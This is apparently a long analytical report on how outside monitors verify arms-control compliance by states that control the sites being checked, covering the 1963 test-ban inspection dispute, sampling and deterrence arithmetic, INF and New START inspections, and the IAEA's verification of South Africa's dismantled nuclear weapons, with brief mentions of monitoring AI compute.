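# Can outside monitors verify compliance by a party that controls the territory or compute being checked?

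## What a monitor has to establish

Verification means checking whether a party to an agreement is keeping it. This is hardest when that party also controls the land, buildings or computers where a breach would happen, because an outsider sees little beyond what the party chooses to show. Governments have faced this problem in agreements on missiles, nuclear material, chemical and biological weapons, and ceasefires. The same problem arises in proposals to limit artificial intelligence, where an outsider would have to check what the chips in someone else's data centre are doing. In this report, the host is the party that made the commitment and controls the site, and the monitor is the outside party that checks. A declaration is the host's own statement of what it has, where it keeps it and what it uses it for.

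### Three inspections or seven

From 1958, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated over a ban on all nuclear tests. Underground tests were the obstacle, because a distant seismograph can detect the shock but a small explosion can look like an earthquake. The Western governments wanted on-site inspections for the doubtful cases. By February 1963, the Soviet Union would accept two or three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven.

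The seven had some science behind it. In the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Test Ban Negotiations and Disarmament* (1963), the record of a hearing on 11 March that year, Adrian Fisher of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency explained that the American figure had been 20 two years earlier. At that time American officials thought that the Soviet Union had about two and a half times as many seismic events of the relevant size as they now believed. The new estimate was about 170 a year. Fisher's staff struck out the ones that lay too deep or out at sea, and ended with 30 to 40 that looked properly suspicious. Twenty divided by two and a half is eight, so the cut to seven more or less followed the earthquakes. (Fisher even thought seven the stricter demand. The old proposal had allowed no visits for tremors below magnitude 4.75, and most of the suspicious ones were below it.)

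Suppose that five of the 35 suspicious seismic events in a year are secret nuclear tests. If a monitor picks events to visit at random and each visit gives a clear answer, three visits have about a 38% chance of catching at least one test, and seven visits have about a 70% chance. If there is only one secret test, the chances fall to 9% and 20%. Whether any of these chances is good enough depends on how much a missed test would matter and how much doubt a government can accept, which seismology cannot determine.

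The Soviet number had even less to do with earthquakes. According to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*, Moscow proposed three inspections in August 1960 and withdrew the idea in November 1961. It renewed the offer in December 1962, after a misunderstanding described in the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. The Soviet side came away from two conversations with the American negotiator Arthur Dean believing that he would accept two to four inspections. Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten, and no interpreter had been present. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, held that more than three inspections would amount to spying.

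Dean Rusk, the US secretary of state, told the senators that no verification system could be completely foolproof. He asked instead for enough checking to deter violations, and for confidence that any undetected nuclear test would not shift the military balance. He also complained that the Soviet negotiators would discuss only the number of inspections. A hundred inspections would be worthless, he said, without agreement on who picks the site, who goes and how long they may search. Senator William Fulbright, who chaired the committee, had observed that Americans were treating the number as a measure of patriotism, and that anyone willing to accept fewer than a certain figure was considered soft on communism.

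In July Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three inspections. The treaty that the three governments signed in August 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, treats both numbers as political judgments about how much uncertainty to tolerate, and draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification for the general point. As Daley reports her account, technical evidence limits the range of defensible answers (instruments have detection limits, and evasion costs money), but political actors decide when verification is "adequate". They can also exploit real uncertainty to argue for their side. For example, a tester can muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Opponents of a full test ban assumed that this would be easy and called any remaining possibility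 of evasion disqualifying, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity and keep it secret. Both sides made technical claims, but the standard they should apply could not be derived from the physics.

### Correctness and completeness

The test ban was easier to monitor than most agreements in one respect, because the monitor's own seismographs supplied the list of places to look. In most agreements the host supplies that list as a declaration, and the monitor has to establish separately whether what the host declared is true (correctness) and whether the host left out anything it should have declared (completeness).

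Checking that a host's declaration is correct is a finite job, because the monitor can work through the listed sites. If the host refuses entry to a declared building, everyone can see the refusal. Checking that the declaration is complete has no such limit, since a hidden workshop could be anywhere in the host's territory. The host knows where it is and the monitor doesn't, and the host also controls which places the monitor can enter and how soon.

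A search that finds nothing may also be weak evidence. Suppose a monitor initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the host is hiding something, and runs a search that would find hidden material one time in five. If the search finds nothing, that chance falls only to about 26%. With a search that would succeed nine times in ten, it falls to about 4%. Because the host controls the site, it has a large say in how thorough the search is.

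How much a monitor can learn without the host's help depends on what is being checked. The US State Department's Cold War-era *Report of the Inspection Study Group* concluded that intelligence alone could probably assess the accuracy of Soviet declarations about bombers, fixed missile sites, major surface ships, and missile submarines and their launch tubes. Intelligence was weak on mobile launchers and on the number of missiles in stock. Mobile launchers and spare missiles are easier to hide than launchers in fixed silos.

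The forms of access run roughly from least to most intrusive:

| Form of access | What the host has to allow | What it can settle | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| National technical means (a state's own satellites, sensors and intelligence) | Nothing | Large or slow-to-build objects anywhere in the territory | Small, mobile or indoor activity |
| Watching a gate | A post or sensor at the exit of one site | What leaves that site | Work inside it, and every other site |
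| Scheduled visits | Entry to declared places on agreed dates | Whether declared items are there on the day | Anything the host moves beforehand |
| Continuous instruments (cameras, seals, meters) | Equipment that stays inside declared places | What happens between visits | Undeclared places |
| Challenge inspection | Entry at short notice to a place the monitor names | A particular suspicion, whether or not the place is on the list | Places nobody suspects, and whatever the host clears out during the notice period |

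The rows are only loosely ordered, since a camera that runs all year may reveal more than a one-day challenge visit. The sharper division is between the first row and the rest. Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, points out that satellites photograph military bases with or without a treaty, while inspectors, cameras and measuring equipment need the host's consent. Only the methods in the first and last rows can directly check for things the host has not declared. A monitor with only gate posts, visits and cameras may therefore know a lot about whether the declaration is correct but very little about whether it is complete.

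### How many items to check

For correctness the monitor rarely has to look at everything. Say the host declares $N$ items and has falsified $d$ of them (a canister that should hold nuclear material holds sand, for example). The monitor picks $n$ items at random. The chance that all $d$ false ones escape is

$$\prod_{i=0}^{d-1}\frac{N-n-i}{N-i}\;\approx\;\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)^{d}.$$

Each false item has a chance of $1-n/N$ of staying out of the sample, and the approximation treats the $d$ items as independent. If the monitor accepts a chance $\beta$ of missing all of them, setting the right-hand side equal to $\beta$ and solving for $n$ gives

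$$n \approx N\left(1-\beta^{1/d}\right).$$

Suppose 10 of 1,000 items are false and the monitor wants a 95% chance of finding at least one of them ($\beta = 0.05$). Then $0.05^{1/10}$ is about 0.741, so $n$ is about 259, or roughly a quarter of the stock. The exact product gives 258, so the approximation slightly overstates the sample needed.

The number of checks needed depends heavily on $d$. If only one of the 1,000 items is false, the monitor must check 950 to have the same confidence of finding it. If 100 are false, about 30 checks will do. Someone therefore has to decide how large a violation matters before the number of inspections can be set, which was also the argument in 1963. The number also depends on the monitor's tolerance for error. With 10 false items, a monitor content with an even chance of finding at least one would need only 67 checks. The formula also assumes that checking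 a false item always exposes it. If that happens only half the time, the monitor needs roughly 518 checks instead of 259.

Sampling covers only declared items, because $N$ is the length of the host's list and an item that isn't on the list can't be sampled. The monitor could check all 1,000 declared items, find every one in order, and still learn nothing directly about an undeclared item in another building. A host who expects good sampling therefore has good reason to keep the declared items in order and cheat elsewhere.

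### When detection deters

A monitor doesn't need to catch every violation if the risk of being caught puts the host off. In the simplest version, a host stays honest when

$$p \times C > G,$$

where $p$ is the detection probability, $C$ the cost to the host of being caught and $G$ the gain from cheating. If the gain is worth 5 and getting caught costs 10, any detection probability above one half deters. This was Rusk's reasoning, and Fisher's as well. Fisher wanted the right to pick any of the 170 events, because a would-be tester could not know which ones the Americans would choose.

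The weakest part of this calculation is $C$, which depends on what other governments do after the monitor reports. If $p$ is 0.7 and $C$ is 10, the expected penalty for cheating is 7 against a gain of 5, so the host should comply. But if the evidence is usually ambiguous (a tremor that might have been an earthquake, a building emptied the week before) and other governments would act on it only half the time, the expected penalty falls to 3.5 and the host gains more by cheating than it expects to lose. If other governments would never act, even perfect detection would not deter cheating.

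False alarms also weaken deterrence. If an honest host faces a chance $f$ of being punished, cheating raises its risk of punishment by only $p-f$, so the condition becomes $(p-f)\times C > G$. With $f$ at 0.3 in the same example, the left side is 4 and deterrence fails again. A monitor that accuses more readily when the evidence is ambiguous raises both $p$ and $f$, so it may not deter cheating any better.

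### What access gives away

Even honest hosts often don't welcome more access. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the access that proves compliance can also expose military weakness, and that this explains why states so seldom agree to limit arms.

Their model has two states. One may secretly invest in new arms in each period, and the other watches for signs of it and can respond with war or an arms race of its own. The host can stay closed, so that the monitor has only its own intelligence, or open up to inspection. A deal that relies on the monitor's own intelligence holds if

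$$\delta\left[\lambda+\tau(1-\lambda)\right]S \;\ge\; \delta\lambda G-k.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the chance that one period's investment produces the weapon, $\tau$ is the chance that the monitor detects the investment, and $k$ is the investment's cost. $S$ is what the two sides together save by having a deal, and so the most that the host can lose by wrecking it. $G$ is now what the host gains from being newly armed rather than caught and punished, and $\delta$ discounts the future. The bracket is the chance that cheating comes to light, either because it works (a new weapon is soon obvious) or because it fails and the monitor detects it. The formula is the earlier deterrence condition with time added. If arming costs nothing and $G$ is twice $S$, the required $\tau$ is $\lambda/(1-\lambda)$, so a host that could arm faster has to be monitored more closely. A 10% chance of success per period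 requires an 11% chance of detection, and a 30% chance of success requires 43%.

If inspections only detected cheating, a deal would always be available, because the host could open up until $\tau$ was high enough, and $\tau$ would never have to reach 100%. But inspectors also learn about defences, stocks and locations, which can improve the monitoring state's prospects in a war. Beyond some point, that state does better by exploiting this knowledge than by keeping the deal. A deal therefore requires a minimum level of openness, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement, and a maximum, which they call the security requirement. If the minimum exceeds the maximum, no level of access is acceptable to both sides.

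How much access a monitor needs depends on where the banned work could happen and what else goes on there. A ban on producing nuclear material for bombs involves reactors and enrichment plants, which are large, few and slow. A ban on turning that material into weapons could require visits to any number of military bases, because the work is small in scale and resembles ordinary explosives testing. Checking the second ban therefore requires more access, and to places with more secrets.

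Britain between the world wars is perhaps their clearest case. The naval treaties of Washington and London limited large warships without any inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident that it would hear of any large excess. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspectors, because conscripts and civilian aircraft factories could switch to war so quickly. Britain refused inspections because, according to its cabinet papers, its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. If France learned of the shortage, it would stop believing in Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. American officials did not want Japan to learn about the defences of the Philippines.

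The superpower cases follow the same pattern. The online appendix to Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* cites a 1963 paper written for the US disarmament agency, according to which the Soviet leadership's main worry about inspectors was that they would bring home targets for a first strike. A 1964 American proposal to freeze missile and bomber numbers, with inspections, led to no agreement. The SALT I agreement of 1972 succeeded without inspectors once satellites could count launchers, which is why it limited launchers rather than missiles. In the negotiations on intermediate-range missiles, the United States first demanded inspections anywhere at any time. Officials in Washington then worked out what Soviet inspectors could do with the same right. They nicknamed the idea "Fruit Loops" because it would have let the inspectors into a breakfast cereal factory. The 1987 treaty provided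 for narrower access. Coe and Vaynman also count Iraq before the 2003 war as a case, one in which inspections threatened the ruler's personal security.

The main objection, shared by Gallagher and several other earlier scholars, is that domestic politics mattered more. Fulbright's remark about patriots fits this view. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks and doves could quarrel over inspections only because inspections were dangerous. If access had carried no risk, both governments could have accepted whatever level of inspection the most sceptical faction wanted.

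That reply works against sceptics who have a fixed standard, but not against those who want no treaty and, as Gallagher describes, raise the standard each time somebody meets it. Coe and Vaynman's evidence on the 1987 treaty is also awkward for their argument. By their account, the Soviet position shifted when political leaders concluded that the generals were hiding disorder and incompetence from them, not secrets that mattered in a war. This looks at least as much like one faction beating another as like a change in the military risk. The problem with the 1964 comparison is simpler. As Coe and Vaynman mention in a footnote, a freeze would have locked in a Soviet disadvantage in numbers, so Moscow had grounds to refuse it whatever the inspections looked like. The trade-off seems to explain quite well which weapons states agreed to limit and how, but less well why a deal came in one year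 rather than another.

Monitoring can be designed to reveal fewer of the host's secrets. A trusted third party can inspect the host and report only whether it complies, provided that neither side's spies infiltrate the third party. Vaynman puts more weight on what she calls demonstrable control, which means using instruments that collect only the agreed facts and that the host can examine to confirm this. Daley wants the same property in any monitoring of AI chips, where records that prove a training run stayed under a limit could also reveal how fast a state can mobilise its computing power. Such instruments help when the evidence of compliance is separate from the secret, but sometimes the two are the same. For example, a host that discloses the locations of its bases to prove that a weapon is absent from them also gives the monitor a list of targets.

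## Missile inspections between Washington and Moscow

In December 1987, US president Ronald Reagan and Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. It required each side to destroy its ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres within three years and banned such missiles from then on. By May 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, according to the U.S. State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*.

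Each government declared how many of these missiles it had and gave the coordinates of its bases. The other side's inspectors compared the list with what they found, watched the destruction, and could come back at short notice. Each side was allowed 20 short-notice visits a year for the first three years and used all 60, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*. The total ban made the inspectors' job easier because, once the three years were up, a single banned missile anywhere was a violation, so nobody had to agree on a count. But the short-notice visits covered only sites that were or had been on the list, and they excluded missile factories.

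### The gate at Votkinsk

The plant at Votkinsk, a closed city in the Urals, needed separate treatment because it had assembled the SS-20, one of the Soviet missiles that the treaty banned, and was still assembling the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the treaty allowed. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* reports that the two missiles had similar first stages, came in canisters of about the same size and weight, and left the plant in similar railcars. The SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three, and their second stages differed in length by 20 centimetres (2.87 metres against 3.07). The plant could therefore have continued to build SS-20s and ship them as SS-25s. Satellites could not see into the canisters, and inspectors who visited only occasionally would have missed any missiles shipped between visits.

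Any missile had to leave the plant to be used, so the treaty put the inspectors at the exit. The United States could keep up to 30 people there around the clock for up to 13 years. They patrolled a perimeter of 4.7 kilometres and checked the vehicles coming out, but they could not enter the plant. Vehicles too small or too light to hold an SS-20 could leave without further checks. For any other vehicle, Soviet officials had to declare in advance whether it contained a missile, and the inspectors could weigh and measure it. Eight times a year they could also have a canister opened and look inside.

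Eight openings a year covered only a sample of the missiles. If 80 missiles left the plant in a year and one was a disguised SS-20, eight random openings would have had a 10% chance of finding it. The United States therefore wanted to use a machine called CargoScan to X-ray every missile leaving the plant, but only enough to measure its second stage.

The same resemblance caused trouble at the bases, because the Soviet army was converting some SS-20 bases for the SS-25. Inspectors there told the missiles apart by their warheads. An SS-20 carried three and an SS-25 carried one, so they gave off different patterns of fast neutrons, which pass through a canister wall. In the summer of 1989, an American team took benchmark readings at one base of each kind, and later teams compared each canister with the benchmark. If the reading differed by more than 50%, the host had to open the canister. The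 inspectors could also pick one canister at random and have it opened, whatever the readings.

No American factory posed the same problem, but for reciprocity the United States let Soviet inspectors monitor a plant at Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the Pershing II, one of the banned American missiles. Between 400 and 500 vehicles went in and out each week, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The inspectors checked large cargo with a tape measure and a measuring rod, looking for anything longer than 3.68 metres and wider than 1.02, the dimensions of the Pershing's first stage. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported four Soviet television cameras at Magna and 28 American ones at Votkinsk. The gap in equipment partly reflects the different tasks, because inspectors could rule out a Pershing stage by size alone but could not reliably tell an SS-20 from an SS-25 that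 way.

### The missile that left without an X-ray

The Americans considered CargoScan ready by early 1990, but Soviet officials disagreed and raised objections about the storage of its magnetic tapes, the operating procedures and the safety of the X-rays. On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile came out of the gate. The inspectors measured it and asked for a scan, but the Soviet side refused. Both sides agreed to park the car in a building inside the American compound, where the inspectors could keep watching it while the two governments argued.

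The car stayed there until 9 March. That evening, plant officials announced that it was leaving and that others would follow without a scan. The American commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, declared that the Soviet Union had denied the United States its treaty rights, and asked for the canister to be opened. Justin Lifflander, one of the inspectors, describes in *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (The Moscow Times, 2015) how they shone torches along the missile and saw three stages, which suggested it was an SS-25. Two more missiles then left after only a manual inspection. The US secretary of state, James Baker, protested to his Soviet counterpart.

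The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sends Arms Pact Protest to Soviets* (1990) reported that Moscow, worried about secrets, wanted to be sure the machine would photograph only as much of the missile as it needed to establish the dimensions. According to Lifflander, the Soviet side also feared for the solid fuel. Officials from both capitals spent five days at the plant and agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns but still let the machine measure what the treaty allowed. The Federation of American Scientists records that the inspectors were scanning departing missiles by the end of March.

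The first missile shows why a fallback method is useful. The Soviet side blocked the best method, but the treaty still gave the monitors a cruder one, which was enough to settle the question. For the other two missiles, Washington had only the kind of evidence that CargoScan was supposed to improve on. It could have called the episode a violation but, according to Lifflander, settled on "ambiguity", which presumably made it easier for the Soviet side to give way. Both governments also risked losing a larger treaty on long-range weapons.

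### Counting warheads under covers

That larger treaty, START, followed in 1991. Its successor, New START, came into force in February 2011 and limited each side to 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers and 1,550 deployed warheads. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* explains that the warhead limit counted the actual warheads on each missile and one for each bomber. START had instead assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, regardless of how many a particular missile carried. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*, the START figures for July 2009 showed more than 5,900 deployed American warheads, when the Pentagon put the number below 2,200. Counting actual warheads gave a more accurate total but made checking harder, because satellites cannot see under a missile's nose cone.

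An inspection under New START began with a data exchange. Twice a year, each government sent the other a list of its missiles, launchers and bombers and their bases, and it reported changes between lists. Every missile and bomber had its own identification number. The inspecting government gave at least 32 hours' notice before its team landed. The team leader named the base to be inspected only after arrival, and the host then had to stop moving treaty-limited weapons there.

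At a missile base, the host first told the inspectors how many warheads sat on each deployed missile. The inspectors then chose one missile. The base crew exposed its front end, with a cover over each warhead to hide the design, and the inspectors counted the covered shapes. If the host said that one of the objects was not a nuclear weapon, the inspectors could test the claim with a neutron detector. A reading above the natural background would contradict the host. (INF inspectors had used detectors to tell one warhead from three. Under New START they used them only to confirm that there was no warhead.)

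The host had to commit itself to a warhead count for every missile before it knew which one the inspectors would open, so each false count risked being discovered. The risk grew with the scale of the cheating. If 50 of a country's 500 deployed missiles carry more warheads than it admits, and inspectors open ten missiles a year at random, they have about a 65% chance of finding at least one false count in a year. If only five missiles are overloaded, the chance is about 10%. A large breach of the warhead limit would probably have come to light within a year or two, while a small one could have gone unnoticed for much longer.

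Each side could make at most ten of these "Type One" inspections a year, which also had to cover bomber bases. It could make eight more visits a year, called Type Two, to check weapons that were not deployed. Inspections stopped in March 2020, after the two governments had carried out a total of 328. If each side had made all 18 of its visits every year for nine years, the total would have been 324, so both sides were using essentially all the visits they were allowed.

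Critics thought this was too little. The Heritage Foundation's *New START* criticized the "gutting" of START's verification rules. START had allowed 28 inspections a year and had kept Americans at the gate of the Votkinsk missile factory until December 2009, whereas New START only required Russia to announce missiles leaving the factory. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation replied that each Type One inspection accomplished as much as two START inspections, and that there were now 35 sites to cover instead of 70. It quoted Admiral Mullen's claim that there would be almost twice as many inspections per site as before, but that ratio counts each Type One inspection twice. If each is counted once, the rate per site rose by less than a third. Still, the critics were comparing New START with a treaty that had already expired. In the fourteen months between the two treaties, the United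 States had no right to inspect Russian missiles.

### Why both sides let inspectors in

Giving inspectors access carried risks for both governments. In 1988 Secretary of State George Shultz told colleagues planning the next treaty that they would have to weigh intrusive inspections against American security, as Vaynman reports in *Enemies in Agreement*. Several features of the missile treaties kept the risks tolerable.

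One was reciprocity. American negotiators insisted on monitoring a Soviet factory gate, and the Soviet Union got to monitor one at Magna, Utah, in return. Each side later closely matched how the other treated its inspectors. The American commanders at Votkinsk often flew to Utah to check on the Soviet team, because Soviet officials kept bringing up how it was being treated. Reciprocity limits what a government will demand as a monitor, since it has to accept the same inspections at home.

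Inspection was also easier because a missile is many metres long, comes from a factory that can't be moved, and spends much of its life in a silo, a submarine or a known base. Inspectors could therefore check a length or a number without seeing how anything worked. Satellites already photographed silos and air bases, so listing their locations revealed less than listing hidden sites would have.

The treaties also protected the satellites. Under the INF Treaty, neither country could interfere with the other's national technical means or deliberately hide missiles from them, though ordinary shelters were allowed. All ten clauses against interference in the arms control treaties that Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari studied in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* are in two-party agreements. For up to three years, the INF Treaty also let each side name a base up to six times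 a year and ask for a better view of certain mobile missiles there. Within six hours, the host had to open the roofs of the launcher sheds and move the missiles into the open, where they stayed until twelve hours after the request so that a satellite could count them. This made up for the difficulty of tracking mobile launchers from space.

None of this explains why the breakthrough came in 1987, and Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security explains the timing only in part. Vaynman's newer argument is that governments accept heavy monitoring when they become unsure about a rival. A government convinced that its rival will cheat signs nothing, and one that trusts its rival doesn't need inspectors. Political upheaval can turn certain distrust into doubt, which makes a deal with strong inspections worth the risk. The argument fits the INF case well, since Reagan's advisers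 were arguing in September 1987 over whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. However, rivals often doubt each other without signing treaties this intrusive.

### What the inspectors missed

The first problem arose outside Soviet territory in March 1990, when it emerged that East Germany had 24 Soviet-made SS-23 missiles, a type the INF Treaty banned. Moscow replied that it had handed them over before the treaty took effect, so they no longer belonged to it and it did not have to declare them. East Germany was not a party to the treaty, so it did not have to declare them either. Inspectors could have found every declared site in order and still not learned about these missiles.

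The dispute that ended the treaty concerned the 9M729, a Russian cruise missile. The ban had no end date, but the right to inspect expired in 2001. In 2014, the United States publicly accused Russia of having tested a ground-launched cruise missile of the banned range. The treaty allowed tests of sea- and air-launched cruise missiles from a fixed launcher on land. American intelligence officials later said they thought Russia had fired the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to a distance well over 500 kilometres, then fired the same missile from a mobile launcher to less than 500 kilometres. Each test could pass as legal, but by their account the two together produced a mobile missile that could reach the banned distances.

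Russia denied this and said the missile's maximum range was 480 kilometres. In January 2019, it displayed the launcher and the missile's canister near Moscow. American officials did not attend, arguing that a display could not prove how far the missile could fly. They were right, because the treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the distance it could fly before running out of fuel, which nobody can determine from the outside of a canister. But the American evidence was also hard for outsiders to check, because most of it stayed secret.

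It is tempting to blame the dispute on the end of inspections, but I doubt that longer inspections would have settled it.

The monitoring at Votkinsk covered one factory, which made ballistic missiles. Short-notice inspections excluded production plants and any site that had never been listed under the treaty. Inspectors at former INF bases might have made it riskier for Russia to station the 9M729 there, but they could not have measured the missile's range.

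Perkovich, in *No Losers*, treats the missile as plain cheating, but suggests that Russia may have come to see the 1987 treaty as unfair to it. If so, better detection would have helped only if the penalty for getting caught had also increased. Washington responded by leaving the treaty, which left Russia free to build the missile openly. The United States announced its withdrawal in October 2018, both countries suspended the treaty in February 2019, and it lapsed on 2 August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019).

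New START counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry, and set no limit on warheads in storage. Inspectors could confirm that a missile carried three warheads on the day of the inspection, but could not rule out that the host had spares to add later.

### The end of access

Both governments stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic but kept exchanging data. When the United States wanted to resume inspections in August 2022, Russia refused. It argued that Western sanctions and travel restrictions, imposed after its invasion of Ukraine, kept its own inspectors from reaching American bases. This was an appeal to reciprocity, which had helped to keep inspectors at both gates in 1990. Ritter, in *Sometimes Humanity Gets it Right*, connects the refusal with President Biden's call for new arms talks shortly before it.

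In February 2023, Russia suspended the treaty altogether. President Putin justified this by saying that the earlier arms treaties dated from a time of trust that had passed. Drozdenko (2026), in *The United States and Russia Can't Give Up on Arms Control Now*, describes the suspension as an attempt to discourage American aid to Ukraine. Russia promised to stay within the treaty's limits but stopped sending data, and the United States responded by withholding its own. This was a weak penalty, since Russia lost only information it had already decided to do without.

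An American assessment quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* concluded only that Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit "by a small number during portions of 2024". Even ten inspections a year would probably have missed a small excess, but without inspections or data the United States could do little more than guess.

In September 2025, Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for one more year after the treaty expired, without verification. President Trump told a reporter that this "sounds like a good idea to me". He later declined the offer and called for a new treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026). New START expired on 5 February 2026.

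Nothing has replaced it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* mentioned reports in February that the two governments had agreed to keep talking. By October, the Russian deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov was telling reporters that there was no bilateral dialogue, according to Vedomosti's *Рябков* (2026). On 19 November, Trump, Putin and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. RTVE's *Rusia abre la puerta a un diálogo sobre "los riesgos nucleares"* (2026) notes that their declaration contained no concrete measures. The next day, Ryabkov said he saw no grounds to expect negotiations soon.

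Each side's satellites can still find new silos, count submarines in port and bombers on airfields, and watch construction at known bases. Mobile launchers remain harder to follow, and New START's ban on interference and concealment ended with the treaty. The biggest loss is the ability to check how many warheads each missile carries. Either country could add warheads to its existing missiles, and the silos would look the same from above.

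## Past weapons programmes in South Africa, North Korea and Iraq

Unlike the missile inspectors, who counted existing weapons, inspectors in South Africa, North Korea and Iraq in the early 1990s had to work out what a government had made in the past, sometimes after it had melted down, buried or poured away the evidence. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states without nuclear weapons keep their nuclear material out of bombs, did most of this work. South Africa invited the inspectors in. North Korea let them in but then refused the most important visits. Iraq had lost a war and had to accept whatever access the United Nations demanded.

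### Fifteen years of South African records

When South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in July 1991, it became obliged to declare all its nuclear material to the IAEA. Its first declaration included hundreds of kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which has a high enough share of the isotope uranium-235 to be used in a bomb. The government did not have to explain why it had made the material, and at first it did not.

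The IAEA's member states asked for a check on whether the declaration was complete. Inspectors could weigh what was in the vault, but to find out whether anything was missing they had to calculate how much the country's two enrichment plants had ever produced. An enrichment plant neither creates nor destroys uranium-235. Whatever goes in must come out again, either in the enriched product or in the depleted uranium left over, apart from what sticks in the pipes. So

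$$P x_P \approx F x_F - W x_W,$$

where $F$, $P$ and $W$ are the masses of feed, product and leftover uranium, and each $x$ is the share of uranium-235 in it.

The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reports an "apparent discrepancy" in the uranium-235 balance at both of South Africa's enrichment plants. At the older plant, which had made the highly enriched uranium, the managers measured this product carefully but had no formal programme for checking their measurements of the depleted uranium, which was worth little to them. A small error in measuring the depleted uranium can cause a large error in the estimate of how much uranium-235 the product should contain. Suppose a plant turns 100 tonnes of natural uranium into 1 tonne of product and 99 tonnes of depleted uranium. If the depleted uranium contains 0.40% uranium-235, the product should contain about 315 kilograms of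 uranium-235. If it contains 0.45%, the product should contain about 265 kilograms. The difference of 50 kilograms is twice the amount that the IAEA treats as roughly enough for one bomb.

The inspectors therefore looked for other traces of production. South Africa had first offered only the older plant's operating records. When the inspectors said this was not enough, South Africa added that plant's accounts and its electricity consumption since 1980, the other plant's records, and the history of uranium imports. A secret production run would have used electricity and feed, and would have required running machinery that was logged as idle. The team made random checks across the whole period and closely examined the times when output had jumped or dropped. The records were consistent with one another and with the declared production.

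Luck helped the inspectors, because many of South Africa's records went back to the mid-1970s even though the rules required it to keep only five years' worth. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an oral history recorded by the American government laboratory PNNL, the inspector Richard Hooper recalls reconstructing 15 years of operations with hand calculators. Specialists from several countries dated the ink and paper of sample pages. Hooper says he never doubted the logs, because the people who kept them had personal quirks that he thought nobody could fake.

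In September 1992, the IAEA reported that it had found no evidence that the declaration was incomplete. This was a weaker claim than saying it was complete, and the discrepancies remained unexplained.

### The bombs behind the uranium

The 1992 report did not say that South Africa had built nuclear weapons. Acting on a tip, the inspectors had visited Vastrap, an air force target range in the Kalahari Desert, where they saw a corrugated-metal building with a large concrete ramp on the floor. Their hosts said the air force used the building for storage and as a workshop. The inspectors found no evidence of a nuclear test. South Africa had not carried one out, but it had drilled a test shaft at the site.

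On 24 March 1993, President F. W. de Klerk announced that South Africa had built nuclear weapons and then destroyed them. *Nuclear verification in South Africa* (Von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, 1995) gives the number as seven, the last unfinished. Perricos, who led inspections in all three countries, says in the oral history that the announcement came as a relief, because South Africa had far more highly enriched uranium than its research reactor could need and the IAEA would otherwise have had to raise the subject itself. That may be so, but the public report of 1992 had accounted for the uranium without addressing what it was for.

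The IAEA now had to confirm the destruction of bombs it had never seen. Kelley (2023), the team's weapons engineer, describes the work in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*. The fieldwork took about 30 person-days. South Africa gave the inspectors a letter promising access to any place and any person, and it kept that promise, but it did not allow questions on two subjects. Inspectors could not ask who had supplied the programme from abroad, because the answers might have led to prosecutions for breaking sanctions, and they could not ask about the aircraft or missiles meant to carry the bombs.

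The job was feasible because South Africa had melted the bombs' uranium into ingots, which inspectors could weigh and compare with the production history. It had also kept important parts of each bomb, with numbers that matched its records. Perricos spent about four days in a vault checking parts against papers in Afrikaans, helped by a Norwegian colleague who could more or less read them. The inspectors then took truckloads of the papers into the desert and burned them so that nobody could use them to build a bomb.

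This made the inspectors' own work harder to check. Perricos's notes went into a safe at IAEA headquarters, and he does not know what happened to them. According to Kelley, the IAEA lost its files on the day-to-day inspections in the late 1990s, and when some of them turned up in 2008, somebody shredded them.

Inspectors never got South Africa's uranium figures to balance exactly. Thousands of waste drums stood on a hillside, and the inspectors could measure only a selection. Work on some of the waste continued until 2012. The IAEA confirmed in August 1994 that South Africa had dismantled its weapons, but it did not formally conclude until 2010 that all the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use or otherwise adequately accounted for. According to South African History Online, some independent researchers still question whether South Africa disclosed all the uranium it had enriched.

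Perricos thinks inspectors can accept more unanswered questions when the host is more open. This has some logic, because a host that lets inspectors go anywhere and question anyone risks being caught if it is hiding something. But that risk is much larger for a hidden factory than for a hidden ingot, since a few dozen kilograms of uranium would fit into a safe that no inspector had any reason to open. South Africa's openness was therefore good evidence that the programme had ended, but weaker evidence that every kilogram had been declared.

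### North Korea's plutonium

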